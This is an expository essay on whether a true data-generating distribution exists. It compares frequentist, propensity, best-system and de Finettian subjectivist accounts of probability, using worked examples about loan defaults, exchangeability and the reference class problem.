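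This definition answers most of Hájek's objections, but it offers much less than a believer in the true distribution wants. Steeger says that the probabilities are objective only in a thin sense and that the tolerance adds a large subjective element. The definition also keeps von Mises's convergence condition but drops his randomness condition, so a country's loans can have a probability of default in this sense without resembling random draws. With a tolerance of two percentage points, 10% would correctly describe the invented country's loans over many years, but not those of any single year.

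*Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) offers another defence, which grounds probabilities in the statistical behaviour that a physical theory predicts for almost all starting conditions. This works for Poincaré's roulette wheel, where almost any distribution of push strengths leads to the same share of red. It doesn't help with loans unless someone has a theory that predicts borrowers' behaviour as the laws of motion predict the wheel's.

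### Popper's generating conditions

Hájek imagines a dart player who improves with practice. Her throws are not identically distributed, but each of them seems to have some probability of hitting the bullseye. Steeger responds by imagining a long series of throws with her skill frozen at its present level. Hájek thinks this concedes his point. He argues that once we have to hold the conditions fixed, the conditions account for the probability and the frequency adds nothing.

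Karl Popper had made much the same point against von Mises in the 1950s. In his example, someone throws a loaded die over and over, and it lands on six a quarter of the time. She also slips in two or three throws of a fair die. These few throws can't affect the limit of a very long sequence, and they belong to the sequence, so a frequentist seems bound to say that each of them had a probability of 1/4 of landing on six. The frequentist can get the right answer, 1/6, by insisting that all the throws in a sequence must come from the same conditions. But then, Popper argued, we may as well say that the probability is a property of those conditions, which he called a propensity.

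The American philosopher Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much as a person has a habit. Peirce located this in the die, whereas Popper located it in the whole arrangement for throwing the die, which Hacking later called a chance set-up. Popper also wanted to make sense of statements about single events in quantum mechanics, such as that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years.

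Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, divides propensity theories into two kinds. In a long-run theory, which he and Hacking favour, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce frequencies close to the probability over many repetitions. A fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. In a single-case theory, which David Miller and the later Popper held, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on one occasion. The same die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three on a single throw. By 1990 Popper was attributing propensities to the whole physical situation, which in practice never recurs.

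Gillies objects that nobody can test a single-case propensity. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 borrowers default. That is about what we'd expect if each had a 10% tendency to default, but it is also what we'd expect if 100 of them were bound to default and the other 900 were bound to repay. Long-run propensities are easier to test, because a stable set-up with a propensity of 10% should repeatedly produce close to 100 defaults per 1,000 loans. But they don't describe the individual loan, and Popper developed his theory partly to cover single cases.

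Critics also complain that the word "propensity" explains nothing. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock remarks that calling a property of a coin-tossing arrangement a propensity does little to indicate what the property is. Others compare the word to the "dormitive virtue" that a doctor in Molière's play uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. This complaint seems unfair for a roulette wheel or a radium atom, because physics can fill in the details. It is much stronger against someone who speaks of a country's propensity to default without an account of what produces it.

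Hájek's case for putting probabilities before frequencies relies on the idea that probabilities explain long-run behaviour. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, denies that ascribing a probability to an outcome, or to a collection of outcomes, explains it. If he is right, explaining long-run behaviour is no longer an advantage of propensities over frequencies. Propensities would still have Popper's other advantage of directing attention to the conditions that someone would have to keep fixed.

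### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 Paul Humphreys argued that propensities can't be probabilities, because the rules of probability allow us to turn a conditional probability around and causes only work in one direction. Suppose that 1% of the patients at a clinic have an illness. A test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of these test positive. Another 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients also test positive. The probability that a patient with a positive test is ill is therefore 90/585, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

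P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

The 90% makes sense as a tendency, because the illness causes the positive result. The 15% doesn't, because the patient was already ill or healthy before the test, and a test result has no tendency to produce an earlier illness. If a propensity theorist must give it a number, the natural choice is 1%, since testing people doesn't change how many are ill. But then the propensities are 90%, 5%, 1% and 1%, and no probability distribution is consistent with all four.

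Predictors often have to supply this kind of reversed probability, as when a program estimates the chance that a disease caused the shadow on an X-ray. The lender's table contains one as well. The defaulters have a total weight of 0.10, and 0.06 of that belongs to people who had missed a payment before, so the probability that a defaulter had missed one is 60%. This makes sense as a frequency, but as a single-case tendency it would have to be a tendency of a default in 2027 to cause a missed payment in 2026. A table of features and outcomes includes the probabilities in both directions, so it isn't a table of single-case causal tendencies.

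One way out is to change the mathematics. James Fetzer and Donald Nute proposed a separate calculus for causal probabilities, and Aidan Lyon has pointed out that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's rules don't require every conditional probability to have a reverse. But Lyon thinks the problem extends beyond Humphreys's example, because many pairs of events have no causal connection, and each of the standard sets of rules will sometimes require a conditional probability for such pairs anyway. *The propensity theory* (2007) tries to solve the problem by restating the account using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about causes.

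The long-run theorist has an easier reply. If the set-up is the whole clinic, including the arrival of patients, then it tends to produce results in which about 15% of the people who test positive are ill. This tendency belongs to the clinic, not to the test result, so no tendency has to run backwards in time. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, lists Gillies among those who think that the paradox doesn't force anyone to give up the ordinary rules of probability. *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling* defends a three-way distinction between propensities, probabilities and frequencies. On this view, a coin's propensity would be its being loaded, which shows up as a chance of heads on each toss and as a frequency over many tosses. Only the chance would have to obey the rules of probability.

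### Lewis's best system

The philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of objective chance that does not require physical tendencies. He considered all the theories that could summarise the complete history of the world, including the future. A good summary is simple, and it is strong, meaning that it covers a lot. If it involves probabilities, it should also fit the actual history by making that history probable. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the theorems of the theory with the best balance of simplicity, strength and fit, and the chances to be the probabilities in those laws.

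Suppose the history consists of 10,000 loans, of which 987 defaulted in no particular order. A list of every loan and its outcome fits perfectly, but it is 10,000 lines long. A theory that gives every loan a 50% chance of default is very simple, but it makes the actual history more than 10^1,600 times less probable than a theory that gives every loan a 9.87% chance. A round 10% fits almost as well as 9.87%, since the history is only about 1.1 times as probable under the exact figure. If 10% is the simpler number, or follows from a rule that also covers other loans, the chance is 10%, although the frequency is 9.87%.

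So Lewis can say that a fair coin tossed an odd number of times has a 1/2 chance of heads, which a finite frequentist cannot. On his account, the three borrowers whose profile had a default rate of 2/3 would get their chance of default from the general pattern among high earners, because a theory with a special clause for them would be more complicated and fit hardly any better.

It is less clear that Lewis's laws of nature would refer to loans. Carl Hoefer's version drops the requirement that chances come from laws, and takes the best system to be the one that is best for us, stated in the language of science and daily life. That system can include chances that trains run on time, and presumably that borrowers default. But its chances depend partly on what people find interesting and easy to use. Lewis's own version has a milder form of this problem, since someone has to decide how much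 simplicity is worth a given amount of fit. He hoped that one theory would be best by any reasonable standard. He also had to choose a language in which to measure simplicity, because any theory is short if we abbreviate it to the letter T. He chose one whose basic terms refer to natural properties, and it is hard to believe that having missed a payment is a natural property.

Hájek's deeper objection is that a history can be unlucky. A coin with any bias could land heads nine times out of ten, and if its whole history is like that, the best summary of that history may give the wrong chance. He suspects that the account confuses the best possible estimate of a chance with the chance itself, though Lewis insisted that it doesn't. The objection is weaker for lending, where nobody has found a chance underlying the pattern of defaults, than for radium.

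### What lies behind a country's defaults

For a country's loan defaults, the accounts support the four claims behind a data-generating distribution as follows.

| Account | The distribution would be | It exists | Records are random draws | Future loans come from it | It doesn't depend on the modeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite frequency | A table of past cases | Yes | No | No | Only once someone has chosen the population and features |
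| Von Mises | The limits of a sequence that never runs | Not if good and bad years come in runs | Would be nearly so, by the randomness condition | Only over the endless run | Only relative to a collective |
| Long-run propensity | A tendency of an unspecified set-up | If the set-up is repeatable | If repetitions are independent | While the conditions last | Once someone has specified the conditions |
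| Single-case propensity | An average of individual tendencies | Perhaps, but nobody can test it | Not identical draws | No | Yes |
| Best system | Part of the best summary of all history | If the summary covers loans | If the summary treats loans as independent | Yes, but a single year can differ | Yes for Lewis, partly for Hoefer |

Under finite frequentism, the true distribution's existence is easy to establish, because an auditor can check the table. But a table of loans from 2016 to 2026 has no loans from 2027 in it. A frequentist could include every loan that anyone will ever make. The table would then contain next year's loans, but an overall rate of 10% would still be compatible with a rate of 15% next year. The problem is most extreme for an endless sequence, because no single year can affect the limit.

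In the invented country, the best-system account would favor a theory with good and bad years over one that treats loans as independent draws from one table, even though the second is simpler. Suppose 500 of 10,000 loans default in a good year. A theory on which each year is good or bad with equal chance makes these outcomes about 10^72 times more probable than a theory with a flat 10% default rate does, and it needs only one or two extra numbers. So even where there is a best summary of a country's lending, the chances in it would probably depend on the state of the economy, and a lender could use them to forecast next year only by forecasting the economy as well.

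A long-run propensity would be the most useful to the lender, because it would hold for new loans as long as conditions stayed the same. The philosopher Roberta Millstein argues that the probabilities in evolutionary theory are objective propensities of kinds of population instead of individuals. Her main example is random drift, in which a population's make-up changes by chance. A population of borrowers might have such a propensity too. But biologists can describe the kind of population they mean by a few facts, such as its size, and can keep many populations of fruit flies under the same conditions to see how they change.

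Lenders have trouble finding conditions that are both stable and repeatable. The condition "someone in this country takes out a loan" recurs all the time, but the default rate under it swings between 5% and 15%. If the conditions also include the interest rate, the unemployment rate, the bankruptcy law and the lender's own terms, the default rate may well be steadier, but that combination might occur for six months and never again. A lender can look for something in between, such as loans on similar terms in years with similar unemployment, and check whether the default rate has stayed steady across those years. If it has, the lender has some evidence for a propensity, and also knows which changes in the economy would be a reason to stop relying on it.

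## Probability as degree of belief

A lender who can't find stable conditions behind a country's defaults still has to decide about the next applicant, and will have some opinion about whether that person will repay. Subjectivists think that a probability is an opinion of this kind, expressed as a number. The Italian actuary and mathematician Bruno de Finetti held an extreme version of this view. In the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and put belief in objective probability in the same class as belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the preface in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*.

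De Finetti accepted the use of probabilities as measures of a person's uncertainty. That uncertainty can be about next year's defaults, a half-forgotten past, or the 2,001st to 3,000th decimal digits of π. Those digits are fixed, and anyone can look them up, but someone who hasn't can reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 10% at any given position. On this view, two lenders can give the same applicant different probabilities without either being mistaken about a fact, because there is no true probability for them to estimate.

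### A bet that loses whatever happens

We can measure how strongly someone believes something by asking what price they would bet at. In *The subjective theory*, a chapter on de Finetti and his English contemporary Frank Ramsey, Donald Gillies imagines a psychologist who measures belief this way. If we apply the idea to a lender, the lender names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an applicant defaults. The psychologist then decides how many tickets to trade at that price, and whether the lender must buy or sell them. Since the lender doesn't know which it will be, naming a price they consider too high or too low could force them into a trade they expect to lose money on. A price of 10 cents means a 10% degree of belief that the applicant will default.

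Suppose the lender prices a default ticket at 10 cents and a repayment ticket at 95 cents. The psychologist sells the lender 100 of each for $105. Exactly one kind of ticket will pay out, so the lender collects $100 and loses $5 whether or not the applicant defaults. If the prices were 10 cents and 85 cents, the psychologist would buy 100 of each for $95 and collect $100, and the lender would again lose $5. A set of bets that is bound to lose is called a Dutch book, and prices that don't allow one are coherent.

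Ramsey and de Finetti each showed in the late 1920s that prices are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability. If the prices obey the rules, every ticket has an expected profit of zero according to the lender's own probabilities, and so does any collection of tickets. Such a collection can't lose money in every possible case, which proves one half of the result.

According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti himself saw problems with using bets to measure belief. He worried that people would hide their real opinions to outwit the bookmaker, and that the value of money isn't proportional to the amount. Squared-error loss offers a way around the first problem, because people penalized by it expect the smallest penalty when they report the probability they actually believe.

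A more serious objection is that coherence is a very weak requirement. A lender who gives every applicant a 99% chance of default and a 1% chance of repaying is coherent. Hájek complains that views like de Finetti's permit opinions we would normally call crazy. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti wanted people to form their opinions by rigorous reasoning from all the available information. That seems to be a fair account of what he wanted, but the Dutch book argument doesn't require such reasoning. Gillies recounts that de Finetti used to have his students give betting prices on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

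### Exchangeability

Statisticians often say that there is a true but unknown default rate. That sounds like an opinion about an objective probability, and de Finetti thought such opinions made no sense. But he showed that someone who has opinions only about loans will often make exactly the same calculations as these statisticians.

The key idea is exchangeability. A person judges outcomes exchangeable if they think any reordering would be just as probable. For example, someone who judges three loans exchangeable thinks that if exactly one defaults, it is equally likely to be the first, the second or the third. A person can make this judgement about the loans without referring to a default rate. Ten loans can turn out in 1,024 different ways, so it generally takes 1,023 numbers to describe a person's opinions about them, but only ten if the person judges the loans exchangeable.

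Exchangeable outcomes don't have to be independent. In the earlier example, good and bad years are equally likely, with default rates of 5% and 15%. Before a year begins, the order of its loans carries no information, so their outcomes are exchangeable. But an early default raises the probability that the year is bad, which makes later defaults more likely.

De Finetti's representation theorem says that all exchangeable opinions about yes/no outcomes have this form, provided that they remain exchangeable however long the sequence gets. There is always a set of rates θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, such that

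P(k defaults in n loans) = w₁ × C(n,k) θ₁ᵏ(1 − θ₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + w₂ × C(n,k) θ₂ᵏ(1 − θ₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + …

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n loans default. Each term is the weight on one default rate times the binomial probability of k defaults if the loans defaulted independently at that rate. If the weight is spread over a continuous range of rates, the sum becomes an integral.

With a weight of 1/2 on each of the default rates 5% and 15%, the probability that two given loans both default is the average of 0.25% and 2.25%, or 1.25%. For independent loans with the same 10% chance of default, it is 1%.

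The weights work exactly like uncertainty about a true default rate, although the lender started with only opinions about loans. Poirier's *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010) explains that for de Finetti the rate is a "mathematical fiction". The weights also represent the lender's opinion about where the share of defaults would settle over a very long run of loans. The lender has to be certain that it would settle somewhere, but Poirier says this certainty holds in the lender's personal world and not necessarily in the physical one.

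A more general version of the theorem covers outcomes of any kind. A lender who judges applicants exchangeable, with each applicant's features and outcome recorded together, must reason as if the applicants were drawn independently from one unknown table like the one at the start, with weights spread over all the possible tables. The unknown data-generating distribution is therefore a way to summarize the lender's opinions.

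### Three lenders learn from the same loans

Suppose the lender who gives equal weight to 5% and 15% makes 20 loans and 3 of them default. That record is about 4.1 times as probable at a default rate of 15% as at 5%, since 3³ × (0.85/0.95)¹⁷ ≈ 4.1. The odds were even before, so they are now about 4.1 to 1, and the weight on 15% rises from 50% to about 80%. The lender's probability that the next loan defaults is now 0.80 × 15% + 0.20 × 5%, or 13%, up from 10% before the first loan.

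Other lenders can start with other weights. The table shows each lender's probability that the next loan defaults, given one of three possible records.

| Starting weights | No loans yet | 3 defaults in 20 | 300 in 2,000 | 1,000 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 5%, half on 15% | 10% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Even across all rates from 0 to 100% | 50% | 18.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| A smooth hump around 10%, worth 20 earlier loans | 10% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

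The second lender follows a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. After k defaults in n loans, the probability that the next loan defaults is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

With enough loans, the second and third lenders agree, although they started far apart. This is the usual reply to the complaint that subjective probabilities are arbitrary, and it is a good but limited one. The first lender gave no weight to a default rate of 10%, only to 5% and 15%. After 1,000 defaults in 10,000 loans, the odds favour 15% by about 10⁴² to 1, because that rate fits slightly better per loan on average. The first lender is coherent and has updated correctly, but is virtually certain of a rate 1.5 times the one in the records.

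For some questions the starting weights matter even when they rule nothing out. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses predictions when every case so far has gone the same way. Suppose none of the first 100 patients to take a drug has had a severe reaction. Laplace's even weights give a probability of 101/1,101, or 9%, that the next 1,000 patients will be fine too. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the weight on a universal law, in this case that the drug never causes such a reaction, which raises the probability to 99%. The results from the first 100 patients are compatible with either choice of weights, so someone deciding whether to approve the drug will also want to know something about its chemistry.

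### Two balls in an urn

De Finetti's equation is not obvious, though Wagenmakers admits in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* that it seems so to him. If someone draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one red ball and one black ball, the result is red then black or black then red, each with probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no weighted average of i.i.d. sequences gives these probabilities. If θ is the probability of red, the probability of two reds would be the weighted average of θ², which is zero only if all the weight is on θ = 0. The probability of two blacks would be the weighted average of (1 − θ)², which is zero only if all the weight is on θ = 1.

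The theorem fails because the exchangeable sequence can't be extended. Konstantopoulos, in *FINITE AND INFINITE EXCHANGEABILITY*, uses a similar urn and points out that these two draws can't be part of an exchangeable sequence of even three. Among any three draws in two colours, at least two must match. If the three draws were exchangeable, every pair would have the same chance of matching, so the first two would match at least a third of the time, but in the urn they never match.

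De Finetti's theorem still holds approximately for a finite population of loans when the loans in question are a small fraction of it. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that if k yes/no outcomes belong to a longer exchangeable sequence of n, some mixture of i.i.d. sequences gives every event involving those k outcomes the same probability to within 4k/n. For 100 loans out of 100,000, the difference is at most 0.4 percentage points. For two balls out of two, the limit is 4, which is uninformative because probabilities can never differ by more than 1. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) notes that the gap between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn.

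The unknown rate is also easier to interpret in the finite case. Any finite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to drawing every ball, without replacement, from an urn whose mix of colours is uncertain. For the 100,000 loans, the lender's weights are then opinions about the share that will default, which an auditor could eventually count.

### Loans from different years

Exchangeability is itself an opinion, and it can be a poor one. Poirier quotes a 1995 textbook by the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues: "in practice, ignorance implies exchangeability". That is sensible advice for someone whose records have no dates or places, but someone who has the dates is not ignorant in this sense.

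A lender makes 10,000 loans in each of two years, and 2,000 of the 20,000 default. Anyone who judges all the loans exchangeable must regard every arrangement of those defaults as equally probable, and so expect about 1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of 21. If a bad year follows a good one, the split might be 500 and 1,500, about 24 standard deviations from that expectation. Changing the weights on different default rates doesn't help, because they affect only the total number of defaults, not the split between years. Judging the loans exchangeable therefore amounts to near-certainty that a recession won't hit only one of the two years, even though it sounds like modest ignorance.

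De Finetti proposed a weaker condition for such cases, called partial exchangeability. The lender can judge that the order of loans within a year doesn't matter, but that the year a loan was made does. The lender then puts weights on combinations of rates, with one rate for each year. With two years and two possible rates, there are four combinations. If each has a weight of 1/4, the lender learns nothing about the second year's loans from the first year's. If most of the weight is on the two combinations in which the years match, a good year makes another good year likely. The same approach works for regions or for branches of a bank.

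It also works when each outcome affects the next. In the coin experiment, heads followed heads slightly more often than tails did. Someone who believes in that effect shouldn't consider all orders of three heads and three tails equally probable, but could give two sequences the same probability if they start with the same side and contain the same number of each kind of step from one flip to the next. HHTHTT and HTHHTT match in this way, but HHHTTT matches neither. As long as the sequence keeps returning to its starting side, opinions of this kind are equivalent to a weighted average of Markov chains, in which the chance of each outcome depends only on the one before it.

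Partial exchangeability makes explicit the important question of how much we can learn about one year's loans from another's. The lender's 20,000 loans come from only two years, so they provide little evidence on this. The lender has to rely on knowledge of the economy or on records from many more years, and those years may not be exchangeable with each other either. Conformal prediction, a way of attaching error margins to forecasts, usually depends on a judgement of exchangeability too.

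A critic could say, with some justification, that de Finetti has only hidden objective probability, because the best reason to judge spins of a roulette wheel exchangeable is a belief that they really are independent with a fixed chance of red. But the reason could also be the equal sectors, the good bearings and the croupier's unsteady hand, none of which is a probability. De Finetti said that a physical symmetry matters to probability only if it leads someone to assign the same probabilities. Poincaré's argument explains why almost everybody who understands the wheel will do so, but nobody has a comparable argument for borrowers in different decades.

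### Acting as if probability existed

The British statistician David Spiegelhalter revisited the old slogan "probability does not exist" in a December 2024 essay in *Nature*, also published in *Scientific American* as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He argues that nearly all the probabilities people use are constructed from judgement and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most cases there is no true probability to estimate. A thermometer can check a forecast of 20 degrees, but no instrument can check a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. His exceptions include roulette wheels, dice, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, and he sets quantum physics aside.

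Spiegelhalter's main example is a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people hospitalized with COVID-19. Among those on ventilators, the researchers estimated with 95% confidence that the drug cut the death rate by between 19% and 49%. The calculation assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of survival. Both assumptions are false, since patients in the same hospital share doctors and some patients are sicker than others. But the effect was strong enough that more realistic assumptions would hardly change the conclusion, and the result saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Spiegelhalter ends with de Finetti's theorem, which he takes to show that people with exchangeable opinions should act as if objective chances were driving events. He concludes that probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is often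 useful to act as if it did.

In September 2025 Gelman partly agreed, in the blog post *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*. He accepts that probability doesn't exist, just as straight lines and angles don't. All three belong to mathematical models, which people use to make predictions and improve when the predictions fail. He objects to singling out probability.

Two surveyors who measure the angles of a triangle drawn on the ground will agree to within a fraction of a degree, although Gelman is right that the triangle only roughly matches the one in a textbook. There is no similar way to settle a disagreement about one loan. A reader of Gelman's post made a related point, that measuring a triangle leaves its angles the same, whereas the probability that the Mariners won a baseball game went from 0.54 to 1 once the result was known. For a roulette wheel, a long record of spins can settle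 a disagreement as measurement does for the triangle, and Spiegelhalter draws his line in roughly the same place.

Costa (2026) raises a different objection in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*. He agrees with Spiegelhalter that probabilities are not features of the world, but thinks the "as if" turns them into a convenient fiction. He argues that for de Finetti, probability is the logic of coherent belief, and its rules are binding because anyone who breaks them is exposed to a sure loss.

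Costa has a point about the closing aphorism, but the disagreement shrinks once we separate two meanings of "probability". For de Finetti, a lender's 13% for the next loan is the lender's actual opinion, which has to fit with the lender's other opinions. The fiction is the true rate of 5% or 15% behind the 13%, and the "as if" in Spiegelhalter's reading of the theorem applies to that rate. De Finetti wrote something similar in his preface, where he called the objective definitions of probability useless in themselves but good as "valid auxiliary devices" within the subjective theory. Berkovitz goes further and argues that de Finetti always regarded probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty, which is closer to Spiegelhalter's position than Costa allows.

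### Lewis's Principal Principle

It is also possible to believe in both kinds of probability. David Lewis, whose best-system account makes chances part of the best summary of all history, thought that science needs objective chances as well as degrees of belief. In that case we need to know how one should affect the other. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, answers with a rule that he calls the Principal Principle:

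C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's degrees of belief before seeing any evidence, A is an outcome, X is the claim that the chance of A is x, and E is any other admissible evidence. For example, someone who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

Suppose you are sure that a coin is fair, although it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis argues that you should still be 50% confident of heads on the next toss. The record is a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but it has no other bearing on the toss. If you aren't sure of the chance of heads, you average the possible chances, weighting each by your confidence in it. Someone who is 27% confident that the chance is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80% should be 62% confident of heads.

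This is the same arithmetic as the lender's 13%. Lewis and de Finetti would make the same forecast from the same weights and update it in the same way, but they disagree about what the weights mean. For Lewis, they are beliefs about a fact, the true default rate. De Finetti, as Berkovitz stresses, assigned probabilities only to things that someone could verify, such as whether a loan defaults, and no one can verify a true rate. Lewis could say that the lender who was certain of 15% is wrong about the world if loans really have a 10% chance of default. De Finetti could say only that this lender will keep losing money to the other two.

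The evidence has to be admissible because some information bears on the outcome other than through its chance. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads. Its owner should be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance is 50%. Lewis thought that information about the past is almost always admissible and that information about how the toss turned out is not, but he offered no definition of admissibility.

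He later modified the Principle because it clashed with his own account of chance. Suppose the best summary of a history of 10,000 loans gives each a 10% chance of default. That summary also gives a tiny positive chance that all 10,000 default. But if they all defaulted, 10% would not be the best summary. So anyone who is sure that the chance is 10% can be sure that they won't all default, while the Principle requires a tiny degree of belief that they will. This conflict is far too small to matter to a lender.

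The rule that past information is admissible matters much more, because it means that a chance in Lewis's sense must already take into account everything that has happened so far. The lender's table gave a 30% probability of default to applicants who had missed a payment before. If one of them lost a job last week, a lender who heard about it would be right to raise the figure. So 30% was not that applicant's chance of default, and the Principle gives the lender no reason to keep using it.

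## Whether one person has a true probability

When a lender knows that an applicant has missed a payment and then lost a job, it can look up how often people with that history default. They are a subset of everyone who has missed a payment, and the lender probably knows other things about the applicant that would narrow the group further. Each group has its own default rate. If this applicant has a true probability of default, either one of the groups must be the right one to use, or the rates must approach a single value as the groups shrink.

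### The reference class problem

Philosophers use the term "reference class" for the group whose frequency serves as the probability for one case. In an invented example, a dentist applies for a loan, and the lender looks up two million past borrowers, taking more and more facts into account.

| Facts that past borrowers must share with the dentist | Borrowers | Defaults | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
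| None | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 10% |
| High income | 300,000 | 12,000 | 4% |
| Also never missed a payment | 250,000 | 7,500 | 3% |
| Also owns a home | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Also runs a dental practice | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| Also everything else on the form | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Also the same name and date of birth | 0 | 0 | None |

Höltgen and Williamson use the case in the row with three borrowers to argue against the idea of a true distribution. If a fourth borrower with that profile repays, the default rate drops from 2/3 to 1/2, whereas one more repayment among the 100,000 homeowners would lower their rate by 0.00002 percentage points. They add that a complete table has to cover future borrowers as well as past ones. Suppose the two defaults have already happened and the third borrower is the dentist. The rate of 2/3 is then exactly right for the whole population, but the only person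 it can still affect will repay.

The logician John Venn raised the problem in 1866. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist, a rule quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. Applying the rule to the dentist still requires deciding whether 400 borrowers are enough. If they were random draws, the margin of error on their 3.5% would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the lender couldn't be sure that dentists differ from other homeowners.

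The rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. These particular numbers imply that Alfred paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians paid but only 10 people paid in all, so someone who paid must be both. If 20 people had paid instead of 10, the numbers would no longer determine whether he paid, and the puzzle would remain.

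Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid methods of predicting disease can also give the same patient very different risks, because they use different risk factors.

The dentist may have a true probability that the lender can't find, or may not have one at all. Hubert reports that Hájek calls these the epistemological and metaphysical versions of the problem, and thinks nearly every account of probability faces some version of it.

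### From groups to individuals and back

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. The statistician Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that the figure seems to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, a genetic testing company. The site gave "up to 87%" as the risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat a group's rate as her own.

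He calls this approach "group to individual". For a frequentist, it requires that the members of the group be alike in every relevant respect. For a subjectivist, it's enough to judge them exchangeable, but the subjectivist may have to give up that judgement after learning something about one of them. The approach can also give two answers for the same person. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 60% of students fail statistics. Someone who knows only Karl's record, and has no reason to think one exam harder than another, should put his probability of failing at 10%. Someone who knows only the exam's record, and has no reason to think Karl better than the others, should put it at 60%. Someone who knows both records has to combine them, and Dawid remarks that it is far from obvious how.

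Dawid finds little evidence that the rate among people who match a given person settles down as we take more facts into account. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks until only that person is left. If the rate did settle, its final value would be the person's "deep" risk. Even for a coin, enough detail about how the thumb flips it and how the air moves might push the probability of heads to 0 or 1.

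Dawid then tries the reverse approach, "individual to group". Each evening a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain, using any method, and we compare the forecasts with what happens on groups of days. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. This test is easy to pass. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes, but fails once someone checks the odd-numbered days separately. The strictest test checks every group of days that anyone could pick out using only the forecaster's information. Dawid proved in the 1980s that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go by.

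This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a unique probability for each case from frequencies, but it does not establish a true probability of rain tomorrow. The forecasters only have to agree in the long run, so either could change tomorrow's forecast to anything and still pass. No method is guaranteed to pass whatever the weather does. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a forecaster who knows wind speeds will settle on different ones from a forecaster who knows only past rainfall. On days when the rainfall forecaster says 40%, the better-informed forecasts will vary but average 40%.

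Dawid says that if he had to assess whether a prisoner would commit violence on parole, he would name the odds at which he would bet. He would let people judge him by how his forecasts had turned out for many prisoners, but not by how close he came to the prisoners' objective risks, because "there are no such things!" He also suggests that the law could specify a few simple features on which to base such forecasts. These forecasts would ignore some relevant facts but would be much easier to check, and a prisoner could still appeal on the ground that something important had been left out.

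### Equally accurate models that disagree

People who run prediction systems don't always share Dawid's caution. According to Höltgen and Williamson, the Austrian employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying it tracked people's real chances of finding work as closely as possible. If such chances existed, we might expect the most accurate models to agree about them.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, tested how much accurate models can disagree. In an artificial example with 400 cases, two models gave the same yes-or-no answers and had nearly the same log loss (0.41 and 0.42), but one gave a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%.

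For each real data set, they then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They compared it with all the other versions of the formula that used the same features and data and had a loss within 1% of the best.

| Prediction | People whose risk at least one rival changes by 20 points or more | Most people for whom any single rival does so |
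|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
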